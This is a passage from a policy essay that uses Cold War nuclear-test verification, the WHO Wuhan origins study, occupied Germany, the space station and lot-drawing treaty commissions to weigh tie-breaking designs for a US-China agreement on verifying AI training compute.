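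After the second explosion, on 14 September, the White House said the experiments had shown the "effectiveness and nonintrusiveness" of CORRTEX, "our preferred method" (Reagan Library, 1988). Seismologists gained more from having a Soviet explosion whose size both governments had measured on site. It confirmed that seismic yield estimates for Semipalatinsk needed a large bias correction. A year later a Soviet journal published the yields of many past tests. For four of them, a seismic station in Norway had recorded a type of wave that travels through the Earth's crust, and estimates from those recordings were within 30 per cent of the published yields.

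The two governments shared their raw data with each other but not with the public. A Soviet deputy foreign minister told an American campaigner that Moscow was willing to release the figures, but Washington still refused. A lawsuit to obtain them ended without success when the Soviet Union dissolved.

### The protocol of 1990

In February 1990 the American government stopped alleging "likely" violations and said in its annual report only that "past evidence suggested" some Soviet tests had exceeded the limit, which allowed that the evidence might have been wrong. In June Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new protocol to the treaty. When one country planned a test above 50 kilotons, the other could measure it with the cable method on site and with three seismic stations inside the testing country. For tests above 35 kilotons, it could send inspectors to take rock samples. The protocol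 therefore included the method each government preferred.

The US Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990. The Soviet Union held its last nuclear test the next month, before the treaty came into force in December, so American scientists never used their new rights at a Soviet site.

Accounts differ on how much credit the experiment deserves. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies credits the scientists' work at the two sites with making ratification possible. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet team in Nevada, thought the personal contact between nuclear physicists mattered more than the procedures. Van der Vink and Paine believe the real obstacle was political, because the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and raised doubts about measurement to delay a complete ban. CORRTEX suited that purpose, because engineers have to install it before an announced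 test and it cannot detect a secret one. Moscow may have accepted it mainly to avoid offending Washington while the two governments negotiated larger arms agreements.

The experiment answered the factual question but did not resolve the policy choice of whether to stop testing altogether. Still, the governments had argued about the factual question for more than a decade, and they settled it within about two years of agreeing to measure together.

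### The study in Wuhan

In May 2020 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) asked it to look for the animal source of the new coronavirus and its route to people. By then President Trump had said he had seen evidence linking the virus to a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where doctors found the first cases, and Beijing had denounced calls for an independent inquiry.

WHO and the Chinese government spent the summer negotiating terms of reference, which WHO published in November. Chinese scientists would do the first phase of studies in and around Wuhan, and an international team would review their results and build on them. China and WHO would both have to approve the team's members. The terms did not provide for an audit of any laboratory.

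The joint COVID-19 origins team had 17 Chinese and 17 international experts. Liang Wannian, a Chinese public health official, led the Chinese experts, and Peter Ben Embarek, a Danish food-safety scientist at WHO, led the international experts. The international members arrived in Wuhan on 14 January 2021, spent two weeks in quarantine holding video meetings, and left on 10 February.

The foreign experts in the 2021 study relied largely on work that Chinese staff had already finished. The Chinese staff had searched about 76,000 medical records from October and November 2019 for illnesses that might have been early COVID-19. They picked out 92 possible cases and concluded that none was COVID-19. The foreign experts wanted to know whether the search criteria had been too narrow. They also asked for the individual records of the 174 known patients from December 2019, but Dominic Dwyer, an Australian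 member, said afterwards that they had received only summaries. Without the records, they could not repeat the Chinese analysis or try a different one.

The team considered four explanations, listed the arguments for and against each, and gave each a label on a five-step scale from "extremely unlikely" to "very likely":

- The virus passed from an original animal host to people through another animal species: likely to very likely.
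- It passed directly from the original host to people: possible to likely.
- It arrived on frozen food: possible.
- It escaped in a laboratory accident: extremely unlikely.

The likelihood labels were not tied to numbers, and the Chinese and international halves of the team had to agree on each one. To assess the laboratory explanation, the team relied mainly on the laboratories' statements that no staff had fallen ill with COVID-like symptoms or had antibodies to the virus. It spent only a few hours at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which studied bat coronaviruses. Another laboratory, belonging to the city's disease control centre, had moved to a site near the Huanan seafood market on 2 December 2019, and the team accepted its assurance that nothing had gone wrong. Critics noted that the team ranked frozen food, an explanation Chinese officials favoured because it suggested the virus came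 from abroad, above a laboratory accident.

On 30 March 2021, the day the report came out, WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said he did not believe the team's assessment of a laboratory incident had been extensive enough. He added that team members had told him they had difficulty getting raw data. The United States and thirteen other governments, including Britain, Japan and Australia, complained in a joint statement the same day that the study had started late and lacked complete, original data and samples. Others objected to the team's inclusion of Peter Daszak, the president of an American organisation that had funded research at the Wuhan institute.

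In August Ben Embarek told the Danish broadcaster TV2 that his Chinese colleagues had at first wanted the report not to mention a laboratory, and that the two sides were still arguing about it two days before the mission ended. He said Liang agreed to include it on condition that the report recommend no specific studies of the laboratory explanation. Ben Embarek also said that a laboratory worker might have caught the virus while collecting samples from bats, which he considered one of the more likely routes. He later complained that English-language coverage had mistranslated the interview. If his account is right, the report's most disputed conclusion was partly the result of negotiation over its wording.

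Tedros had proposed a second phase of the study in July, to include audits of laboratories near the first known cases. Within a week Zeng Yixin, a vice-minister of China's National Health Commission, rejected the proposal and accused its drafters of arrogance towards science. Some useful data appeared in early 2023, when Chinese scientists briefly posted genetic data from swabs taken at the Huanan market in January 2020. Foreign scientists who downloaded it found that some samples containing the virus also contained DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch it.

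In 2021, WHO set up a new expert group of 27 members, which published its conclusions in June 2025. The group judged that most of the available evidence supported spread from animals, either directly from bats or through another species. It said it could neither investigate nor exclude a laboratory accident because China had not supplied the material it needed, including hundreds of virus sequences from early patients, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the city's laboratories. One member resigned, and three others asked to have their names removed from the report.

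By then each government had published its own answer. In April 2025 the White House put up a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin, and a Chinese government paper suggested that the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States.

### Why the results differed

In 1988 the US and Soviet governments knew before the explosion which instruments they would use and what each one measured. A reading of 140 or 160 kilotons could surprise them, but neither could say afterwards that the method was unfair. The 2021 Wuhan team had no such method for turning evidence into a label like "extremely unlikely", so its members had to negotiate the label.

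The Wuhan study was also uneven, because only China had anything to lose from it. In 1988 each government had opened its own test site to the other's scientists, and the American explosion was the one that appeared to break the limit. Chinese officials responded to the Wuhan study by demanding investigations of American laboratories. WHO probably could not have made the study reciprocal, since the first known outbreak was in China.

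The scientists in 1988 had to determine how well two methods of measuring nuclear tests worked. Their findings were directly relevant to the old accusations, but no result could have proved anyone guilty. The scientists in Wuhan in 2021 were investigating where the virus had come from, and nearly every possible answer would have embarrassed someone.

The two cases also differed in ways unrelated to how the governments designed the inquiries. Physicists can schedule an explosion and measure it as it happens, but the start of a pandemic cannot be repeated. Some of the evidence was also gone before any foreigner could look for it, because Wuhan had closed and disinfected the market on 1 January 2020. Washington and Moscow wanted an agreement in 1988, while Washington and Beijing showed little sign of wanting one in 2021. Two cases cannot show which of these differences decided the outcome. But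 a training run that ended weeks ago is much more like the Wuhan outbreak than the Nevada explosion, and that is a strong reason for an AI panel to do most of its work before anyone makes an accusation.

### A calibration panel for data centres

Suppose the two governments in the data-centre dispute had set up a panel when they signed their agreement, with six engineers from each. The panel would run the same measurements at two data centres, one in each country, on known examples of the four uses an umpire would have to tell apart: initial training, fine-tuning, practice attempts in reinforcement learning, and answering users. The engineers would use openly published models and public text so that neither side gave away secrets.

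Each government would choose half the computing jobs and seal the list. The visiting engineers would measure power use and network traffic and say which job they thought was running before opening the list. They would learn how often their measurements identified the job correctly at each site.

Those results lead to a relation much like the seismologists'. Let t be the true share of chip-hours spent on training and s the share that the instruments label as training. If the instruments recognise 95 per cent of training hours and mistake 10 per cent of the other hours for training, then

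s = 0.10 + 0.85t.

The figures here are invented, but any real instrument would have a pair like them. Now suppose the second site serves very large models, each spread over many chips that exchange data constantly. That traffic resembles training, so the instruments mistake 40 per cent of the non-training hours for training, and the relation becomes

s = 0.40 + 0.55t.

If the operator of the second site uses a quarter of its chip-hours for training, as the operating government claims, the instruments will label 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.25, or about 54 per cent, as training. An analyst who knows only the first site's relation will calculate a true share of 51 per cent. The legal maximum in the data-centre dispute is about 48 per cent, so an innocent operator would appear to be over the limit. This repeats the Nevada error, and measuring known work at the second site would correct it.

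The measurements would take little computing. To estimate a 10 per cent error rate to within three percentage points, the engineers would need about 400 separate one-hour readings of non-training work. They would also want some of the jobs to fill the whole building, because small jobs produce little of the traffic that large ones do. Running all 2,000 chips for an hour at 40 per cent of capacity takes about 3 × 10^21 operations, below the 10^22 at which the draft treaty discussed earlier would require approval.

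After an accusation, the panel would take a reading at the disputed site and apply that site's relation to it. The panel's two halves would not have to agree on what the result should be, because they would have agreed on the constants before either knew which government those constants would help. This seems to be the most valuable feature of the design, because it settles the constants while both sides have some reason to be honest about their instruments.

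The panel would also do well on most of the five questions about outsiders. Neither government would have to accept a foreign judge, the known jobs would reveal almost nothing, and the panel's question would be technical. If one government left the agreement, the other would keep the data it already had.

#### Keeping the calibration valid

A calibration is valid only for the conditions under which it was made. The OTA report warned that seismologists might learn little about one part of a test site from a known explosion in another part with different rock, and it advised banning tests outside calibrated areas. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that large data centres may use only chips and networks the panel has measured. Companies adopt new chips every year or so and change their training methods more often, so the panel would have to repeat its measurements perhaps twice a year.

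Disguise is a worse problem for computing than it was for large explosions. A country can in principle muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a big cavity, but OTA calculated that a 150-kiloton explosion would need a cavity more than 32 metres in radius before the signal began to shrink. Most experts did not think a muffled test above 10 kilotons was credible. Software engineers could make a training run look like ordinary customer traffic for much less money, though the run would be slower. Each half of the panel should therefore also try to fool the other's instruments, and the panel should record how often each succeeds, although a government would probably keep its best method secret.

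### What already exists

Published research describes several of the methods, but few finished tools exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. Inspectors could check the register by repeating some of the work in a data centre that both governments trust not to leak secrets, but nobody has built such a data centre yet. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to classify work from power use alone if a determined state tried to prevent it, but that it might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code, which would give them correctly labelled examples. A joint calibration would supply such examples without opening a company's code, but they would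 come from public models instead of the company's own.

Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128, for instance, could keep fast links inside the group but have only a slow link to the rest of the building, which could send answers to users but not handle the constant exchanges of a large training run. Inspectors would need to see the cables but not the code. The panel could test how slow the link must be, which is easier than recognising disguised work. Scher and Thiergart add that most of the methods they survey need years of development.

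Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019. According to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), each side has also published three reports on AI terms. A joint list of terms could prevent some disputes over what counts as training. Xiao Qian, the Tsinghua centre's deputy director, also wants the two governments to support joint discussion of evaluation and safety testing. All of this work concerns methods, and none of it has involved both countries measuring the same machine with their own instruments.

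Reciprocity seems to matter a good deal to the Chinese participants. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter published in May 2026, quotes Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who favours exchanging methods for evaluating models but says China would not accept frameworks "defined unilaterally by the US". A panel that measured both countries' data centres using constants they had worked out together would meet her objection. Officials in Washington might be less receptive, because they could see the measurements as a way for Chinese engineers to learn how American data centres run.

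Scientists outside government could start joint fact-finding, as they did with nuclear tests. In May 1986, while American officials were complaining that they had no data from inside the Soviet Union, the Natural Resources Defense Council agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place three seismic stations around the Kazakh test site. The following year the White House rejected a proposal from members of Congress for twelve official stations. A university in each country could run the same computing jobs on chips it already owns, and the two could exchange the readings.

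Shipping the instruments may be harder than agreeing on them. In 1979 the United States proposed a seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then the United States had decided that its export controls, tightened after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, did not allow it to send the equipment. Export controls could also block measuring devices for AI chips.

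### Where a split panel leaves the tie

Calibrated instruments cannot settle a case that is too close to the limit. In the fine-tuning version of the data-centre dispute, the accusing government's total is 1.04 × 10^24 operations, 4 per cent over the limit. If the instruments were accurate to a factor of 1.3, the accuracy claimed for both nuclear methods, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 1.35 × 10^24, and each half of the panel could defend its own government. The negotiators of the 1974 treaty foresaw this difficulty and allowed one or two slight, unintended breaches a year, a provision known as the "whoops" clause. An AI agreement could treat a reading within the margin of error as no violation, though this would let governments use slightly more computation than the limit allows.

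The panel could also split over a kind of work it had never measured, or over whether the operator had shown it all the chips. The commissions in the 1914 treaty had members from third countries to resolve such splits, but a joint panel has none.

Much of the trouble in Wuhan came from the need for one agreed text. An AI panel could be required to release its readings to both governments within, say, ten days, whether or not its members agree on what they mean. Each half could then write its own conclusions and list the further measurements it wanted. Neither half could remove items from the other's list, so nobody could trade away a line of inquiry as Liang and Ben Embarek apparently did. Two contradictory conclusions published with the same data would be more useful than compromise wording, because other scientists could check them.

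These rules would not settle whether fine-tuning counts as training or whether to raise the limit, and more measurements would not help. The panel also needs the host's permission each time it enters a building. A government with something to hide could refuse, and its six engineers could block any attempt by the other six to insist.

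## Dividing decisions between the sides: occupied Germany and the International Space Station

Two governments that cannot agree on a subject could divide the decisions between them instead of making them together. Neither would have a vote on the other's share, so they would need to agree only once, on who decides what.

### When a split beats a coin toss

Suppose governments A and B disagree about two subjects, X and Y. Getting its way on X is worth 3 to A, and getting its way on Y is worth 1. For B, the values are reversed. If they toss a coin for each subject, each government can expect half of 3 plus half of 1, which is 2. If A decides X and B decides Y, each gets 3 for certain.

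The gain disappears when both governments care most about the same subject. If X is worth 3 and Y is worth 1 to both, the split gives one government 3 and the other 1. The total of 4 is no higher than the average from the coin tosses, and the government offered Y has no reason to accept.

A split can also fail because one side's decisions harm the other. Suppose B does A some harm, h, when it decides Y, and A does B the same harm when it decides X. Under the split each government gets 3 − h. With coin tosses each harm happens only half the time, so each government can expect 2 − h/2. Coin tosses are better than the split if h is more than 2, and if h is more than 3, even leaving both subjects undecided is better than splitting them. A government that took risks with dangerous AI could do its rival far more harm than the rival gained from being free to make its own decisions at home.

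### Germany after 1945

The Allies who defeated Germany divided authority over it by territory. The European Advisory Commission's *Agreement on Control Machinery in Germany* (1944) gave the American, British and Soviet commanders-in-chief supreme authority, each in his own zone of occupation. They governed jointly as a Control Council in "matters affecting Germany as a whole". The Council met at least every ten days, and its decisions had to be unanimous. France became the fourth member in 1945. The agreement named nobody to decide whether a matter affected Germany as a whole.

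It also had no rule for what would happen if the Council could not agree. Washington filled that gap in its own orders. Under the US Department of State's *Directive to the Commander-in-Chief of the United States Forces of Occupation* (1945), the American commander was to carry out the policies the Council agreed on and, where it had agreed on none, follow his instructions from Washington. American officials expected the other commanders to receive similar orders. A vote against a joint measure therefore stopped only that measure, and each of the four commanders could then do as his government wished in his own zone.

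France was the first to block the Council on a large scale. At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, to which France was not invited, the other three powers had agreed to set up central German departments under the Council. France feared a strong Germany and wanted to detach its western industrial regions, the Rhineland and the Ruhr. In October, Murphy (1945), the American political adviser in Germany, reported that officials had left even the pooling of German staff and documents for the new departments "in suspense" because of the French position. President Truman responded by calling for a change to the Potsdam agreement so that one power could no longer nullify the decisions of the other three.

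Caffery (1945), the American ambassador in Paris, sent home a summary of an editorial by the Socialist leader Léon Blum, who thought his own government's refusal hard to defend. Blum blamed all the difficulties in Germany on the "fatal mistake" of creating four zones instead of one joint occupation, and he saw the Council as the only remedy. He also criticised a French diplomat for offering to give up the veto in Berlin if the United States accepted French views on the Rhineland and the Ruhr. The diplomat was proposing a trade in which each side would get its way on the subject it cared about most, but Washington did not take it up.

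The zones soon began to take over the Council's work. In July 1946 the American military governor, Joseph McNarney, argued that no zone could support itself and offered to join his zone economically with any other power's (McNarney, 1946, *U.S. Military Governor Joseph McNarney’s Statement to the Allied Control Council*). Only Britain accepted, and the two zones merged their economies in January 1947. A year later the Americans told the Council about new plans for the merged zone, which they described as economic and not political. According to a telegram to the US Department of State (1948), they said the Soviet Union and France could still join, and the Soviet member, Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, read out a prepared attack on the plans.

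#### The currency

Money was the hardest subject to divide by place, because notes that one commander issued could buy goods in another's zone. The United States had given the Soviet Union plates for printing the occupation currency in 1944, and nobody else could check how many notes the Soviet authorities had printed. By 1947 all four powers agreed that Germany urgently needed new money, but they could not agree on where to print it.

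The Americans proposed printing at the state printing works in Berlin, under four-power control. The Soviet member wanted to print in Leipzig as well, in the Soviet zone. In early August the British member objected that experts from all four powers had found no technical need for a second site. He called the failure to agree the "most humiliating of all disagreements", according to a telegram to the US Department of State (1947). On 11 August the Soviet member argued that the Council should not deny itself Leipzig's large printing plants when the matter was so urgent (Murphy, 1947).

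Early in 1948 Sokolovsky said he could accept printing in Berlin under four-power supervision, and in February the Council told its finance officials to start, as Riddleberger (1948) reported to Washington. So a body that required unanimity could reach a compromise, though it took about six months. But the United States had secretly begun printing separate notes the previous autumn. It needed the compromise less because it could introduce those notes in its own zone without anyone's consent.

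The Council collapsed a few weeks later. On 20 March Sokolovsky, who was chairing, demanded to know what the United States, Britain and France had decided about western Germany at a conference in London. They answered that the conference had only made recommendations. The British member complained that the Soviet side did not report what it did in its own zone. Sokolovsky then read a prepared statement, declared the meeting over and left with his delegation. Murphy (1948) told Washington that the three remaining members agreed he had no right to end it that way. The Council did not meet again during the occupation.

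Sokolovsky complained in *Statement by Vassili Sokolovsky* (1948) that only the Soviet side still accounted to the Council for its zone, and that the Western powers' actions in theirs under the London decisions "cannot be recognized as lawful". Each side accused the other of using its zone to settle matters that belonged to all four powers, and nobody had the job of deciding which matters those were.

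The Soviet authorities still wanted the currency committees to meet on 24 March, but the Western powers stayed away. They introduced the Deutsche Mark in their zones on 20 June, and the Soviet zone got its own new currency a few days later. The newspaper report *Russians May Postpone Currency Reform* (1948) quoted a radio commentator in Leipzig who accused the Western powers of making the division of Germany final.

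The most dangerous dispute was over Berlin, which the split did not cover. The city lay inside the Soviet zone, but the four powers governed it together. The British *Note to UK Prime Minister’s Office summarising currency reform plans* (1948) explains that the Western powers had left Berlin out of their currency reform because they hoped for a four-power agreement there. When the Soviet authorities announced that their new currency would circulate throughout the city, the Western powers were willing to accept it if all four controlled its issue. The talks failed, each side brought its own money into Berlin, and Soviet forces cut the roads and railways to the western sectors for almost eleven months.

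The rules did not cause the Cold War, since the powers wanted different futures for Germany and would have quarrelled under any procedure. Letting each power run its own zone kept the zones working while the Council was deadlocked, which unanimity alone could not have done. But a power satisfied with what it could do in its own zone lost little by blocking a joint decision, and each separate measure made the next joint one harder to reach.

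### One station, several owners

The partners in the International Space Station divided authority over its parts. The United States, Russia, Canada, Japan and a group of European governments signed the agreement in January 1998. *Registration and Jurisdiction Aspects of the International Space Station* (Zhukov, 1999), by a Russian space lawyer, describes a dilemma in the negotiations over whether to treat the station as a single object. The partners decided against it. Under the text printed in the Government of Canada's *Civil International Space Station Agreement Implementation Act* (1999), each partner registers the modules it provides and keeps "jurisdiction and control" over them and over its own nationals anywhere on board.

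On the International Space Station, an invention made in the Japanese laboratory counts as made in Japan for patent purposes, whoever made it. The partner that provides a module decides whether a proposed use of it is peaceful. If an astronaut is accused of a crime, his or her own country has the first right to prosecute. If the crime affected another partner, that partner must hold consultations before it can prosecute. It may then do so only if the astronaut's country agrees or fails to promise within 90 days to send the case to its own prosecutors.

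The partners still have to share an orbit, a power supply and a timetable. The rules for those decisions between Washington and Moscow are in NASA's *Memorandum of Understanding Concerning Cooperation on the Civil International Space Station* (1998). The top body for running the station is a Multilateral Coordination Board with a representative of each partner's space agency and an American in the chair. A disagreement there goes through these steps:

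1. The members try to reach consensus.
2. If they cannot do so in the time available, the chair decides.
3. A partner that objects can ask for consultations, which may go up to the heads of the space agencies and then to governments. Until the consultations end, it may refuse to carry out the decision on its own modules.
4. If consultations fail, the partners concerned may go to mediation or arbitration, but only in a form they agree on.

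Issues that are mainly political go straight to consultations, and the chair cannot decide them. No board decision can change each partner's rights under the memorandum. Russia therefore accepted an American casting vote that it could suspend for Russian modules by objecting.

For the station's design, the memorandum created something closer to an equal-seat body. A committee with one American and one Russian co-chairman, who decide together, hears appeals from a technical board that NASA chairs. While an appeal is pending, Russia does not have to apply the board's decision to its modules, and NASA may go ahead with its own. This resembles the German rule, under which each power could act as it chose in its own zone when there was no joint decision.

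#### Why the station held together

On the station, each side depended on the other. Russia agreed to supply the module and the cargo ships that control the station's position and push it back up when it loses height. The United States supplied the main solar panels, which were to provide an average of 75 kilowatts. Russia was to add its own 19-kilowatt power module, but it never flew, so the Russian modules came to rely heavily on American electricity.

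This arrangement survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. When Washington announced sanctions, the head of the Russian space agency, Roscosmos, publicly asked who would save the station from an uncontrolled fall. In July his successor announced that Russia would leave after 2024. The agreement lets any partner withdraw on a year's notice, but Russia stayed. Also in July 2022, NASA and Roscosmos signed a deal to carry each other's crew members, so that at least one American and one Russian would be on board if either country's spacecraft stopped flying. According to *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend International Space Station Operations to 2028* (2026), a report in The Moscow Times, a later head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, and NASA's acting administrator agreed to run the station until 2028 and to work on bringing it down by 2030.

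The arrangement has worked partly because the station is a civilian laboratory, and no partner has to hand over classified data unless it agrees to. Russia also had no other station to send its cosmonauts to. Even so, the split has left some disagreements unresolved. A small tunnel in the Russian part has leaked air since 2019, and in 2024 NASA feared that it could fail catastrophically, which Roscosmos thought unrealistic. NASA could not order a repair. The two agencies instead agreed to close the hatch between the American and Russian parts whenever the crew opened the tunnel, which let each keep its own view of the risk.

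China is not a partner in the International Space Station. Since 2011, a clause in NASA's yearly funding law, the Wolf Amendment, has barred the agency from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies. Congress can make exceptions, and NASA may go ahead with an activity if it consults the FBI and certifies to Congress that there is no risk of passing on sensitive technology. China has had crews on its own station since 2021, so the two countries work separately in space.

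The same clause covers Kratsios's White House office, which plays a large part in American AI policy. In 2011 the office hosted Chinese officials despite the ban. Congress's auditors found the spending unlawful, while the Justice Department held that the clause could not restrict the president's diplomacy. If an AI agreement gave that office a role in joint work with China, someone would have to settle that legal dispute first.

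### Three ways to divide decisions about AI

Washington and Beijing could divide authority by territory, by type of risk or by stage. In the data-centre dispute, the three splits would put the answers in different hands:

| Question | By territory | By type of risk | By stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the work was training? | The operating government answers | Nobody has the final word | Nobody has the final word |
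| Does fine-tuning count as training? | The operating government answers | Nobody has the final word | The government that writes the tests and definitions |
| Should the limit rise? | Each government sets its own | Nobody has the final word | The other government |

#### By territory

Each government would have the final word on data centres on its own soil. Of all the tie-breaks, this one best avoids what both governments have refused. It needs no outsider, so most of the five-part test does not apply. Inspectors would need permission to enter, which American law already lets a president refuse, and no judge would rule on China without its consent. The arrangement is also close to Kratsios's view that AI governance must be local.

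Dividing decisions this way would leave the joint body with almost nothing to do. The operating government could announce that a quarter of its operations went to training, that fine-tuning does not count and that its limit is now 3 × 10^24. The accusing government could say the opposite about its own data centres, and neither would have broken a rule. The only difference from having no agreement would be whatever the two governments tell each other. Even that can fail quickly, as Sokolovsky's complaint shows, because a government that suspects it is the only one reporting honestly will stop. The governments could at least promise to publish the same figures for every large site, such as how much work went into training and how much into answering users. Neither could check the other's figures, but a false one would be on record if evidence came out later.

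The harm also crosses borders. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked over the internet, and a model trained in one country can be copied to another in hours. In the terms of the earlier example, h could be far above 3. The two countries' networks have no equivalent of the space station's hatch, or at least none that either country could close without great harm to itself.

Both governments would claim a say over some data centres, as both sides did over Berlin. When a Chinese company rents American-designed chips in Malaysia, Washington claims authority over the chips, as its November 2026 export rules show, and Beijing would claim authority over the company. One remedy, modelled on the space station, is to register every large data centre with one government, wherever it is located. The natural choice is the government whose company trains the model, because it can punish that company.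 Washington would probably object that this gave Beijing authority over chips the US is trying to control.

The station partners' dependence on each other is harder to copy. A partner that cut off the station's power or thrusters would endanger its own crew. China depends on the United States for advanced chips, and the United States depends on China for rare earths, but each has restricted those supplies to put pressure on the other, since doing so only costs money and causes delays.

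#### By type of risk

One government could make the final decisions on biological risks, such as which models must refuse to help design a pathogen, and the other could make them on cyber risks. This division would benefit both if they cared about different risks, but both probably care most about cyberattacks. They also use cyber operations against each other, and neither would let the other write the cyber rules.

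Decisions about biological risk look easier to divide, since neither government gains if a terrorist gets a pathogen. But if their interests really coincide, they are unlikely to tie, so there is little need to divide these decisions.

One model can also fall under both subjects. The same system may be able to help someone make a virus and break into computer systems, so a ruling that keeps it off the market for one reason also settles the matter for the other subject. A limit on training compute is meant to guard against many dangers and belongs on neither government's list. In the data-centre dispute, each government could claim the case as its own subject, and the two would argue about the boundary between subjects, as the four powers did in Germany.

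#### By stage

One side could write the tests or definitions and the other could then set the threshold, much as one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a slice. The power to set the threshold cancels the advantage of writing the definition. In the data-centre dispute, suppose the operating government defines training as initial training only, which counts 0.52 × 10^24 of the 1.04 × 10^24 operations the accuser complains of. The accuser can then halve the limit to 0.5 × 10^24, which puts the site 4 per cent over, exactly as it would be under the wider definition and the full limit of 10^24.

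The lowered limit works only while fine-tuning and initial training use equal amounts of computation. A developer that knew the rule could legally cut initial training to 0.4 × 10^24 operations and use the other 0.64 × 10^24 for fine-tuning. The accuser would have to lower the limit again each time developers changed their methods.

When one child cuts a cake and the other chooses a piece, the cutter has a reason to cut evenly because they get the piece left behind. A threshold lacks that safeguard because it applies to both countries but can affect them differently. Suppose the best American model scores 70 on a test of dangerous ability and the best Chinese model scores 60. If Beijing sets the threshold after seeing the scores, it can pick 65 and stop only the American model. If Washington sets it, it can pick 75 and stop neither. The government that acts second has the advantage, whichever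 stage of the decision it controls.

The governments could reduce this by setting the threshold before anyone runs the tests, within a range agreed at the start, and by swapping roles every year. A government that wrote an unfair test one year would face its rival's test the next. Both governments would still want to move second in the first year. Neither would have a better claim to it, and drawing lots might be the only way to choose that neither could call biased.

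## Deciding by lot: the Jay Treaty commissions and the slave-trade courts

Governments have broken ties by lot since at least the 1790s, usually by drawing the name of the person who would cast the deciding vote. Each side accepted an even chance of losing and did not have to trust an outsider.

### The fifth commissioner

In November 1794 Britain and the United States signed a treaty to settle quarrels left over from the War of Independence and newer ones about British seizures of American ships. Chief Justice John Jay negotiated it for the Americans. The treaty referred three of these quarrels to joint commissions. Under the text in *The Jay Treaty 1794*, each government named the same number of commissioners, who then had to agree on one more. If they could not agree, each side proposed one person, and one of the two names was drawn by lot in front of the commissioners already in office.

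The first commission had to decide which river the earlier peace treaty meant by the "St. Croix", which formed part of the border with what is now Canada. Its British and American members agreed on a third member, the New York judge Egbert Benson, so they did not need to draw lots. The three decided unanimously in 1798, and both governments accepted the decision.

The second commission met in Philadelphia to decide how much the United States owed British merchants for pre-war debts that American laws had kept them from collecting. In his *Special Message*, President Washington nominated Thomas FitzSimons and James Innes as the American members. The four commissioners could not agree on a fifth, so they drew lots, and the British candidate, an Englishman named John Guillemard, was chosen. This gave Britain three votes to two. In 1798 the board held that debts American states had confiscated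 before the peace were still owed, a costly principle for the United States.

The third commission, in London, dealt mainly with the seized American ships. This time the lot went to the American candidate, John Trumbull, a painter who had been Jay's secretary during the treaty negotiations. The British members, now in the minority, soon objected that the board had no power to reopen cases that British appeal judges had decided. They stayed away until the Lord Chancellor, Britain's senior judge, advised that the board could determine its own powers.

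Each side had won one draw, and in both cities the side that lost stopped the board's work by staying away. Under the treaty, a board could act only if the fifth commissioner and at least one member from each side were present. In 1799 the American members in Philadelphia stopped attending, which left the debt commission unable to act. Britain then had its members stop attending in London. Nobody had cheated in the draws, but each draw had decided which side held the majority on every claim that followed, and British creditors alone had claimed more than £5 million.

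The governments negotiated an end to the stalemate. *Amity, Commerce, and Navigation (Jay Treaty)* lists a convention of 8 January 1802 that supplemented both articles. The United States agreed to pay £600,000 in place of whatever the debt commission might have awarded, and the London board went back to work. By 1804 it had awarded American claimants more than $10 million. Each government could hold up something the other wanted, which probably helped them reach a bargain.

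### Judges, arbitrators and slave ships

From 1817 Britain used lots in its campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. In treaties with Portugal, Spain and the Netherlands, and later with Brazil, each country let the other's navy stop merchant ships suspected of carrying enslaved Africans. A "mixed court" then decided whether to condemn or release the ship. The court's decisions were final, and the captives on a condemned ship went free.

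Each country appointed a judge and an arbitrator to the court. If the judges disagreed, they drew lots to choose one of the two arbitrators, who consulted both judges and cast the deciding vote. *Slavery in Diplomacy*, by the British Foreign Office's historians, notes that few of these officials had any legal training.

*Antislavery Courts* (Martinez, 2008) reports that the British–Brazilian court in Sierra Leone decided 109 cases, 81 of them with no Brazilian judge present. In the other 28, the two judges agreed 18 times and disagreed 10 times. In all ten disagreements, the arbitrator drawn by lot sided with the judge from his own country, so the draw decided the outcome.

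Arbitrators elsewhere did not always side with their own country's judge. In a case in Rio de Janeiro in the early 1840s, the British arbitrator sided with the Brazilian judge. His British colleague found this so odd that he wrote to London to explain that the arbitrator had refused to discuss cases with him beforehand. London replied that the two could properly confer in a friendly manner, which made another independent vote less likely.

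The lot did have one clear benefit for Britain. Martinez points out that even a government that told its judges to side with the slave traders could have secured acquittals in only about half the cases. Under a unanimity rule, it could have blocked every condemnation.

#### Similar ships, opposite verdicts

Britain and Brazil disagreed for years about ships that traders had fitted out for slaving but that had no captives aboard when the navy stopped them. In 1835 their diplomats signed an amendment that would have let the courts condemn such ships, but Brazil never ratified it, so Brazilian judges voted to release them while British judges in Sierra Leone voted to condemn them. In 1842 the court heard the cases of two similarly equipped ships, the *Galianna* and the *Ermelinda*, and chose an arbitrator for each by lot. The British arbitrator got the *Galianna* and condemned it, and the Brazilian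 got the *Ermelinda* and released it.

John Dodson, the British government's legal adviser on these questions, thought the treaty did not cover empty ships. He also called leaving the matter to chance "very unseemly" and said the two governments needed to reach an understanding, but they never did. The courts had to decide what the treaty meant, and drawing lots could settle that for one ship without settling it for the next.

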